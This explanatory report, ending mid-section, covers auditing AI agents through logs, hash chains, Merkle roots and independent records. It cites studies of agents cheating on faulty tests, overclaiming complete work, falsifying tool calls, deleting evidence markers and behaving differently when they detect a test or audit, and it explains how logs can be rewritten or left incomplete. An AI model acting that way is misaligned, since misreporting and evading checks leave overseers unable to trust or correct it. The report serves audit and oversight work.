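# Access to Logs and Records in Auditing AI Agents

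## AI agents, their records and the people who check them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, a database or a command line. Auditing an agent means comparing what it did with what its operator, its users and the law allowed. The auditor is rarely present while the agent works, so the comparison depends on records, which are stored traces of what the agent received, did or caused. The comparison fails when those records are missing, when the firm that holds them withholds them, when someone has altered them, or when the party being audited is their only author. Blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, have a similar problem, because members of the network need to know that a batch of data has been published before any of them can check it. Blockchain engineers have developed a solution,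 and parts of it may also work for agents.

OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the relation between user and agent as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the problems that arise when one party acts for another and knows things the other does not. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, whether it may hand work to other agents, or how often it should ask for consent. Whether the agent makes a large profit or loses all the money, the user needs records to find out how it settled those points.

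### One run, from instruction to effect

Zhao (2026) constructs a small teaching case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A firm's document agent is allowed to read one folder, summarise it and email documents. On 4 March 2026 it sends an outside recipient an email with an attachment, which the case labels tx-19.

The harness is the software that runs an agent. It prepares the model's input, passes on the model's tool calls and usually writes the log, a record to which entries are added automatically as events happen. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model instructions, a list of tools and the user's message. The model answers with either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the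 model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user gets a reply. When an agent uses a mail system, for example, the model only writes the name of a tool and its arguments, and the harness carries out the action.

The earliest trace is the agent's inputs: the user's message, the standing instructions, and any documents the agent retrieved. The harness may not have a full record of them. Codex, for example, sends a structured request to OpenAI's server, which assembles the prompt and controls the content of the system message at the start. Even a perfect copy of the request therefore does not exactly match what the model received.

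Investigators need records of versions as well as inputs. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose mortgage chatbot steers a customer towards a product that the underwriters later call unsuitable. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live in that channel, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and who approved the release. According to the paper, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many deployments. The available tools can change too, and Bolin notes that an outside server supplying tools to Codex can revise its list in the middle of a conversation. Such a list shows only which tools an agent could use, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls for incident reports to document the ones it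 did use.

The model writes reasoning text to work out what to do before it acts. Codex receives a readable summary of this text and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt, so an auditor who has only the customer's files can read only the summary. When a long conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces the history it sends with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. The earlier text survives only if someone stored it elsewhere.

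The tool call comes next. The log entry for tx-19 gives the agent's version, the user, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the permission the agent relied on and the time, 10:02:14. Such an entry is useful because it includes the arguments (here the recipient and attachment). *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the contrasting example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data. An auditor can learn from that log only that the agent looked something up.

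Approvals create their own records. For tx-19, the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, logged at 10:02:11 that a named user had approved sending that attachment to that recipient. An approval can also change the meaning of the action that follows it. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email triggers a policy check. The agent rewrites the email and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log records only that the final email was sent, nobody can tell whether it was an ordinary email or a way around the policy.

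Last, the action leaves traces in systems outside the agent. The firm's mail gateway logged the delivery of tx-19 at 10:02:15, with a fingerprint of the attachment that the gateway had computed itself. Some effects do not pass through a checkpoint like this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that a command can alter the operating system and the programs around it. The traces may then be in system logs that nobody thought of as agent records.

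A transcript is the full text of a run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Operators do not necessarily keep one. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording retrieved documents and the text of search queries optional, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also makes recording the chat history sent to the model optional. Some of this is reasonable because messages often contain personal data. But a log that follows the defaults can show which model ran and when without including what the model read.

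### Who writes each record

| Part of the run | What it can leave behind | Usual writer | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and reading | Messages, retrieved documents | Harness | Operator |
| Set-up | Model, tool and policy versions | Operator's deployment systems; model provider | Each for its own files |
| Reasoning | Full text or a summary | Model provider returns it; harness files it | Operator for the filed copy |
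| Tool call and result | Tool name, arguments, returned data | Harness | Operator |
| Approval | Permission with approver and scope | Authorization server, or the agent's own chat window | Whoever runs the server or the chat window |
| Outside effect | Delivery, payment, booking, changed file | Mail gateway, bank, supplier, operating system | The owner of that system |

The harness dominates in practice as well as in this table. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the run's record in every one. Storing the record elsewhere does not change who writes it. In the hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the log sits outside the harness and survives its crashes, but the harness still writes the entries.

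An independent record is one that neither the agent nor its harness writes or can change. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) build their proposal on such records in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The draft, which was submitted to the body that sets internet standards, expired in November 2026. In their design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own side of an exchange, and a shared identifier links the entries. The service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already noted that the operator's log is better for understanding the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log is better for understanding the tool's effects.

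Independence comes in degrees, though. In Zhao's case, the team that runs the agent does not control the gateway, but the same firm owns the agent and the gateway. That may be enough independence for an internal auditor. An outsider in a dispute with the firm has less reason to accept it, because the audited party (the developer or operator whose agent is being examined) would then be the whole firm.

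### Monitoring, auditing and verifying a computation

Monitoring happens during an agent's run, while someone can still stop it, whereas auditing happens afterwards and checks the run against a policy, a contract or a law. The same software can do both. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes automated scanners that work either live or on stored logs. A monitor can also produce the evidence for a later audit. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a filter that holds each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis writes a signed entry for each call, and in a test of 1,000 calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to establish compliance and assign responsibility.

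Verifying a computation is narrower than either, because it means checking only whether this model produced this output from this input. The direct method is to run the model again with the same input and settings and compare the results. This requires access to the model and may still fail to reproduce the output exactly, because small numerical differences between machines can change the text. Another method is attestation, in which evidence from the computing environment, often rooted in its hardware, shows what software was running. For tx-19, a successful verification would establish that the firm's model, given that folder, wrote that request to send an email, but not that anyone had approved the email or that it was sent. The firm's policy concerns approval, recipient and attachment, so an auditor could find that tx-19 complied without verifying the computation.

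### The auditor, the regulator and the counterparty

An auditor checks whether a claim is true. In Zhao's case, the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had prior approval. The records may support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. The auditor needs every such email, because a single unapproved one would make the claim false.

A regulator checks whether the operator followed the law. This can involve the same emails, but if a statute requires logging, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems, the regulator may also check whether the operator kept its records properly.

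A counterparty is a person or firm that deals with an agent, or feels its effects, without controlling it. It wants to know whether it owes something or is owed something. It might be a supplier holding an order that the buyer now disowns, or a restaurant with a booking that nobody honours. Kuehlewind and Birkholz observe that conventional logs typically record that a payment happened without linking it to the user's intention or to any approval. A supplier usually has its own copy of the order, but not the other side's record of whether the agent had authority to place it. It needs perhaps one entry out of thousands, and needs it before the dispute is over.

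Logs contain personal and confidential material, so neither the auditor nor the supplier can simply ask for everything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests redacted logs for initial incident reports and more complete logs for investigators when an incident merits it. It therefore matters which properties of a record a person can check without reading all of it.

### Integrity, completeness and availability

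Suppose a purchasing agent has a limit of $500 per order. On Monday it places four orders, for $40, $60, $900 and $25, and its log should contain four matching entries.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. If the operator's staff change $900 to $90 on Tuesday and then promptly give the auditor all four entries, integrity is the only property that fails.

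A record is complete if it covers every relevant event. If the harness crashes just after placing the $900 order and never writes the entry, only completeness fails, because the other three entries are exactly as the harness wrote them and the auditor receives them immediately.

A record is available if the people who need to check it can obtain it when they need it. It can be accurate and unaltered but still unavailable, for example if its four entries stay on the operator's server until the supplier's deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

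The edited log and the log with the gap both look tidy, and neither shows an order above the limit. A supplier who never receives a file at least knows there is a problem.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle roots

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value. The same file always gives the same hash, even a small edit gives a completely different one, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. If the supplier had received the hash of the $900 entry on Monday evening, it could have detected Tuesday's edit by hashing the edited entry and comparing the two values. Logs often use a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one.

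To sign a log entry digitally, the signer uses a secret key to compute a signature over it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that entry, but not that the entry is true. If a harness records a $900 order as $90 and signs the entry, the signature is still valid.

A commitment is a short published value, usually a hash, that fixes data without revealing it. A bare hash is a poor commitment to guessable data. If the data is a whole-dollar amount up to $1,000, for example, anyone could hash every possible amount and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing, keep the number secret, and disclose it with the data later. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want to let operators register only the hash of an agent's conversation in a shared log and keep the text under their own control.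 They concede that registration still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time.

One hash over the whole of Monday's log would commit the operator to all four orders, but the supplier would then have to see all four to check one. A Merkle tree gets round this by hashing in pairs. With H for the hash function, and a secret random number in each entry:

```
h1 = H(entry 1, $40)       h2 = H(entry 2, $60)
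h3 = H(entry 3, $900)      h4 = H(entry 4, $25)

h12 = H(h1, h2)            h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)
```

The operator publishes only the last value, the Merkle root. To show the supplier that entry 3 belongs to Monday's log, the operator hands over the entry, its random number, h4 and h12. The supplier hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If anyone has changed $900 to $90 since Monday, the values will not match. The supplier learns nothing about the amounts of the other three orders. A proof takes two extra hashes for a log of four entries and only about twenty for a log of a million.

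The operator can also compute a root over a log that never contained the $900 order. The root doesn't change if the operator deletes all four entries or refuses to show them to anyone.

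## Why a claim about an agent cannot be checked without records

Suppose the operator of the purchasing agent assures a supplier that the agent kept to its $500 limit on Monday. Whether this is true depends on the four orders the agent placed that day, for $40, $60, $900 and $25. A claim about an agent's conduct is about particular actions, so the supplier can't check it by learning that the agent's instructions mention the limit or that the agent usually respects limits.

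A verdict therefore needs evidence about those actions, though not necessarily a list of them. If the agent can pay only with a card that the bank blocks above $500, the bank's confirmation that the block was on all day rules out a larger payment. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, describes a product demonstration of this kind. The agent was free to make refunds under $25. Its $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped one for $40. But someone still needs a record showing that the block was on and covered every way the agent could pay.

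Suppose the only evidence is the operator's log, which has entries for $40, $60 and $25. The log looks the same whether the agent placed no fourth order or the operator left one out, so reading it more carefully doesn't help. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, found the same limit in records of institutional decisions, such as the release of an image for a campaign. He defined four mechanical checks on such records, and a false record passes all of them. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or falsifying what they recorded.

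The supplier can therefore accept the operator's claim only if it can obtain records and knows who wrote them. The writer matters because a list of Monday's payments is stronger evidence when it comes from the bank than when it comes from the operator, even if the two lists are identical.

### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao turns this argument into a definition. A claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

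- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain from named writers
- the rule for deciding.

ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of historical financial information, requires practitioners to ask before accepting the work whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone opens a log.

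The firm with the document agent says that "a person approves every external email". This claim does not specify a policy version, a period, the records to check or who writes them. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each of these emails must be covered by a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The records to check are the agent's log from the operator, the grant log from the team that runs the authorization server, and the mail gateway's delivery log from the IT department.

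The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a batch of documents to the same recipient. A customer might have pictured someone reading each message, so a customer who hears that the claim is "supported" needs to know which claim that was. Fixing the details in advance also stops the operator from looking at the emails first and then choosing a version of the policy that those emails satisfy.

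An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions conformed to the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. An auditable claim can still be undecidable, for example because someone lost a log. None of the verdicts determines whether the firm broke the law or who is liable.

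### The March emails in five states of evidence

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of evidence, labelled A to E.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lists an approval step and a tool that can send email to any domain. The auditor can tell that the agent had more freedom than its task required, since the task involved a single outside lawyer. But the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

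State B adds the three logs for tx-19, from the agent, the authorization server and the gateway. All three record the same recipient and attachment, and the server's log shows that a user approved the grant beforehand. This email complied with P-7, but the March claim also covers every other delivery in the gateway's log, and the auditor has not matched those yet.

State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log lists no grant for it, only a confirmation under a user's account in the agent's chat window. The gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers the email, so the records contradict the March claim. Under P-7, a click on "confirm" does not count as approval, although many people would regard it as such. Zhao points to AIMS, a draft internet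 standard for agent identity, under which such a confirmation is likewise not authorization by itself. The user may well have meant to send the email, and the verdict does not settle that question.

In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. On the surviving records, tx-31 looks much like tx-23, an email without a grant. But a grant may have existed and been recorded in the lost log, so the verdict on tx-31 is undecidable. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, nobody can decide compliance from the log, however many events it covers.

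If the migration had destroyed an hour of records from before 6 March, and someone might have issued a grant in that hour that was still valid, tx-23 would also be undecidable.

In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, so the email violated P-7 if the agent sent it and the server's log is complete. But the gateway recorded only the shared account, so its log can't show whether the agent was the sender. The operator therefore gets a better verdict with a gateway that records less.

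Taken one at a time, the five states would leave the March claim as follows:

| State | Verdict on the email | Verdict on the March claim | What the auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: configuration only | None | Undecidable | Records of the emails sent in March |
| B: tx-19 | Complied | Undecidable | A matching grant for every other delivery |
| C: tx-23 | Violated P-7 | Contradicted | Nothing further |
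| D: tx-31 | Undecidable | Undecidable | The lost server log |
| E: fourth email | Undecidable | Undecidable | The identity of the program that sent it |

The problem in state E also occurs in practice. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects instances of agent activity on the public internet. One entry, from October 2026, describes what may be an agent searching historical newspapers in five archives, and lists the model and operator as unknown. The searches left traces, but until someone identifies the operator, nobody can check any operator's claim against them.

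### Why contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it

The March claim is about every email in scope, so one email was enough to contradict it, while a perfect match for tx-19 did little to support it. To show that the claim is true, the auditor has to know that no emails are missing from the set.

Zhao proves both halves of this in a simple model. A world is one possible history of the period, including its records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Consider two worlds in which emails a and b have valid grants and email c has none:

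```
World 1    emails sent: a, b       agent's log: a, b    claim true
World 2    emails sent: a, b, c    agent's log: a, b    claim false
```

An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same thing in both worlds, so they must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

The result on coverage generalises this. No sound rule ever returns "supported" if, whatever happened in March, one more violating email could have gone out without changing the independent records the auditor reads. Signing the agent's log doesn't help, since the omitted email was never in it, but a gateway log does, because it contains c in World 2.

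The result on authorization concerns policies that require a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, here the recipient and the attachment. If even one action lacks such an approval in the independent records, no sound rule returns "supported", because the same records could exist if nobody had given the approval. A server log showing that a user approved "send email" is not enough if it omits the recipient. AIMS would permit such a log, because its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not these arguments.

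Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. If the records show an action in scope, and a complete grant log has no grant that covers it, the claim must be false if the records are accurate.

These results depend on assumptions about who can write which records and how accurate those records are. Zhao assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. Zhao also assumes that when an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

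Each assumption can fail. Agents sometimes falsify log entries. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) found falsified tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though Redwood Research notes that all of the falsification was small in scale. False entries weaken contradictions that rest on the agent's own log. The coverage result still holds, because allowing for false entries only adds to the histories that fit the records. The assumption about approvals can fail because an agent that operates its user's browser could click "approve" in the user's session, and the server would log a human approval.

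The gateway covers only what passes through it. An agent with a command line might upload the file to a website instead, and no delivery log would list it. Zhao acknowledges that the results give only necessary conditions, and that supporting a claim would also require something like a gateway that no action can bypass.

A more basic limit is that a sound rule must never be wrong. Professional auditors sample and tolerate small errors, but Zhao does not address either practice. An auditor who had compared the agent's log with the gateway's for eleven months and found no gaps might reasonably trust the agent's log for the twelfth. The proofs do not rule this out, but the auditor would be making an estimate based on eleven months of independent records.

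### Testing the agent from outside

An auditor who cannot get the logs may still be able to test the agent, for example by sending it a thousand requests and counting how often it emails a file without approval. Such a test can refute a general claim. If the firm says its agent cannot send a file without approval, one such email proves the firm wrong.

Tests can also give estimates with known error rates. *CertClaim* (2026) describes a way to check whether a coding service runs the model that its provider advertises. The method caps the probability of falsely accusing an honest provider at a level chosen in advance. It also accounts for a provider that substitutes another model in only some sessions and adapts to the auditor. However, it gives a customer no direct answer about which model handled a particular session last month.

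Suppose tests show that one in every 1,000 emails the agent sends is unapproved, and that it sent 500 emails in March. If the emails are independent of one another, the probability that at least one was unapproved is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. This estimate can help a buyer decide whether to buy the agent, but it doesn't show whether tx-23 had a grant.

Even this calculation assumes that the agent behaves in March as it did in the test, and there is good evidence against this assumption. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs that a model had recognised a test were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment evaluations as in production traffic. Recognising a test also seems to affect how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about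 its situation led to more covert behaviour.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) measured how agents respond to the prospect of an audit. Agents were given 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, so that no correct solution could pass every test. In half of the runs, a note told the agent that a human auditor would review every file change. With the note, Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% (57 of 60 runs) to 43% (26 of 60), and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 97% to 75%. Three other models cheated about as often with or without the note. These comparisons were exploratory, but for at least two models, behavior when told of a review was a poor guide to behavior when not told.

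Better tests narrow the gap. In the first of these studies, simulated deployments produced signs that the model recognised it was being tested at rates much closer to those in production. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model Beam mentioned being tested at similar rates in evaluations and in real use, except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. This measure misses any recognition that the model does not put into words.

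The provider can also interfere with an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that fairness audits are open to manipulation when the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. For instance, a provider that can tell the auditor's queries from its customers' could answer the two differently.

### Judging the agent by its outcomes

Perhaps it doesn't matter how an agent did its work if the result is right. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss this objection under the slogan "a win is a win" in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A customer whose goods arrive on time at the agreed price may not care how the agent bought them, and doesn't need a transcript to check the price.

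Many rules govern how an agent may act, whatever the result. Tx-19 and tx-23 both ended with a delivered attachment, but only one of them complied with P-7. Kirgis and colleagues give similar examples from software. An agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying the finished patch from the project's history. One failed run may end in a minor syntax error and another in the deletion of a whole branch of the code, but both receive the same pass-or-fail score.

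Several studies have counted such cases on τ-bench and its successor, where agents serve simulated customers under a written policy and are scored mainly on the final state of a database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, such as a false statement about the policy. A model judged the runs from full transcripts, and a manual analysis of 131 cases also found flaws in the benchmark. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs with perfect outcome scores by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the agent had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them.

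How much these violations matter depends on the purpose of the broken rule. Skipping a confirmation step does little harm if the customer wanted the change, but the step also protects customers who don't. When a rule guards against rare or delayed harm, a run of good outcomes is weak evidence that the agent follows it.

Outcome scores can even misstate how often agents succeed. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the logs showed that customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often.

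The state of an agent's workspace after a run can also mislead. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports trials in which a file had the same name as a library, so that a program loaded the file instead of the library. The file's code left a marker when it ran. Some agents ran the code and then deleted or overwrote the marker. In another trial, an agent that had not run the code wrote its own report where the marker would have been. The researchers could tell these cases apart only because they had file-system logs from outside the agent.

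Some evidence of outcomes is an independent record. For example, a gateway's delivery entry or a bank statement can contradict an operator's claim. A supplier that only wants to know whether a payment arrived can check its own account.

### Asking the agent what it did

Agents usually report on their work when they finish a task, and they will answer questions about it. An accurate report would save a lot of reading.

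Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how accurately agents report their own work. They asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to describe the review's scope. They then compared the reports with the transcripts. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. It claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

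The researchers designed these tasks to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found similar problems in ordinary use in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, which analysed 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Omissions are normal in a summary, but some claims had no basis in what the agent had done. One report said "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched through test files and never run a test. Reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan, which is when a reader most needs to know what happened.

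A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, some agents changed a correct solution to satisfy a faulty test and then truthfully reported that all tests passed. Five of the seven models cheated, in 467 episodes. The agents recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in their reasoning in 97% of these episodes, but explained it clearly in their reports in 30%. Asking agents in advance what they would do worked no better. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas and then cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs.

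Two Claude models never cheated in 240 runs, and they reported the faulty test in 238. But a reader who has only the report cannot tell whether it is honest. In all these studies, the researchers found the discrepancies by comparing reports with logs. The harness's log is good enough for a developer checking its own agent, because the model does not write it. It is much weaker evidence for a supplier in a dispute with the operator, because the operator controls the harness.

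An agent's admissions deserve more credit than its denials. In about a fifth of the incomplete reviews, the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything, and an auditor could start from that disclosure. If an agent says it sent an email without approval, the auditor can look for that email in the gateway's log, but if it says it sent none, the auditor has to check the log for the whole month.

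For some work, the agent's own account is enough. Neely thinks a chat log is sufficient for an agent that drafts a summary or books a meeting, but not for one that spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. In a dispute over such a transaction, he writes, people first ask who authorised it and within what limits.

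## Altered records and missing records

An operator that wants to prove what its agent did will often offer a tamper-evident log, which lets anyone who checks it detect later changes. An auditor needs other evidence to tell whether the log is complete. The operator can record actions at a point every action must pass through, or prevent the agent from acting until a record exists. If the operator does neither, the auditor can estimate how many actions are missing from the log.

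### A hash chain of four entries

Monday's four orders were for $40, $60, $900 and $25. To chain the log, the harness computes a hash for each entry from the previous hash and the entry itself, beginning with a fixed value h0:

```
h1 = H(h0, entry 1, $40)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2, $60)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3, $900)
h4 = H(h3, entry 4, $25)
```

The log stores each hash beside its entry. An auditor checks the log by recomputing the hashes in order and comparing them with the stored ones.

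If someone deletes entry 3, entry 4 now follows entry 2, so the auditor computes H(h2, entry 4). The result doesn't match the stored h4, which the harness computed from h3. If someone instead changes $900 to $90 in entry 3, the check fails there because the edited entry no longer produces h3.

The last entry has no such protection. If someone deletes entry 4, the other three still match their hashes. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) points out that a chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, because it is just a shorter chain.

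### Rewriting the chain

Anyone can compute H, including the operator. To hide the $900 order, the operator can change the amount and recompute every hash from that point on:

```
h3' = H(h2, entry 3, $90)
h4' = H(h3', entry 4, $25)
```

An operator that alters a hash-chained log can recompute the hashes so that the new chain passes every check. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They rank signed logs highest because a third party can verify a signature without relying on the system that produced it. That ranking makes sense against an intruder who lacks the signing key, but an operator that holds the key can sign the altered entries as well.

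A checkpoint does restrain the operator. It is a copy of the latest hash, held by someone the operator does not control. If the supplier received h4 on Monday evening, the operator cannot produce an altered log that ends in h4. The checkpoint also exposes the deletion of entry 4, because the shortened chain ends in h3. In Zhao's state E, no outsider held a checkpoint, so the operator could have rewritten the agent's entire log before the auditor saw it.

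A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. In exports from the system that Shaw tested, up to several hundred entries at a time had no checkpoint yet, and a database administrator could have deleted the newest of them unnoticed. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and give the auditor a checkpoint for one and the supplier a checkpoint for the other. Both versions would pass, and the auditor and supplier would discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints.

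Checking a single old entry in a chain is also awkward. Every later hash depends on that entry, so the supplier would need all the entries between it and the checkpoint. Merkle trees avoid this problem. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a Merkle-tree log of agents running on a person's own computer. The proof that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 entries takes 448 bytes, the length of fourteen hashes. With another short proof, someone who holds Monday's root can check that Monday's log is the beginning of the current one, which means that entries have only been added since.

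Zhang acknowledges that a person with full administrator rights could stop PunkGo, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, the owner normally has those rights. The owner can still use the log to see what an agent did, but a supplier in a dispute with the owner would want a copy of the tree's root that was stored elsewhere before the dispute began.

### An order that never reaches the log

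Now suppose the harness never writes an entry for the $900 order. The chain then looks like this:

```
h1 = H(h0, entry 1, $40)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2, $60)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3, $25)
```

The entries have consecutive numbers and every hash matches. If the supplier holds h3 as a checkpoint, that matches too. Deleting an entry breaks a link that the harness had already made, but in this case the harness never made one.

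Zhao derives a corollary from the coverage result. If one more violating action could have happened without changing the independent records, then signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's own entries cannot justify the verdict "supported". The proof reuses the two-worlds example. An action that the audited party leaves out changes neither its signed entries nor the checkpoint, so both worlds still look the same to the auditor.

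The corollary also applies to checkpoints held by outsiders, because a checkpoint is only a fingerprint of what the operator chose to write. But an operator that has to hand over a checkpoint every hour has at most an hour to decide which orders to leave out. It cannot wait until a supplier complains three weeks later and then remove the relevant entry. Checkpoints therefore help against an operator that starts out honest and later has something to hide, but not against one whose harness drops entries from the start.

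Financial auditors have long treated altered records and missing records as separate questions. ISA 315, an international auditing standard that Zhao draws on, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record). To test completeness, auditors start from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books.

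### A valid chain over a false log

Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false records during its runs. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain flagged none of the 28 false records, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

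The chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because each hash covered whatever the harness wrote, true or false. The outside log's result is more informative because that log could have done worse. A separate program recorded every request the harness sent to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared this log with the harness's log, counting anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as a fabrication.

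Reading the false logs carefully was a poor substitute for this comparison. The researchers asked two models whether each log was a faithful account of the run. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged 8 of the 14 to be unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest logs. Invented sentences were easier to spot, and Sonnet 5 flagged all 14. In a larger test, the researchers changed one place in each of 115 logs. Twenty people took part, and three of them read each log. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones.

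Logs can also lose entries by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 365 unaltered logs that Dai and colleagues compared with the outside log, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

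### Recording at a point every action must pass

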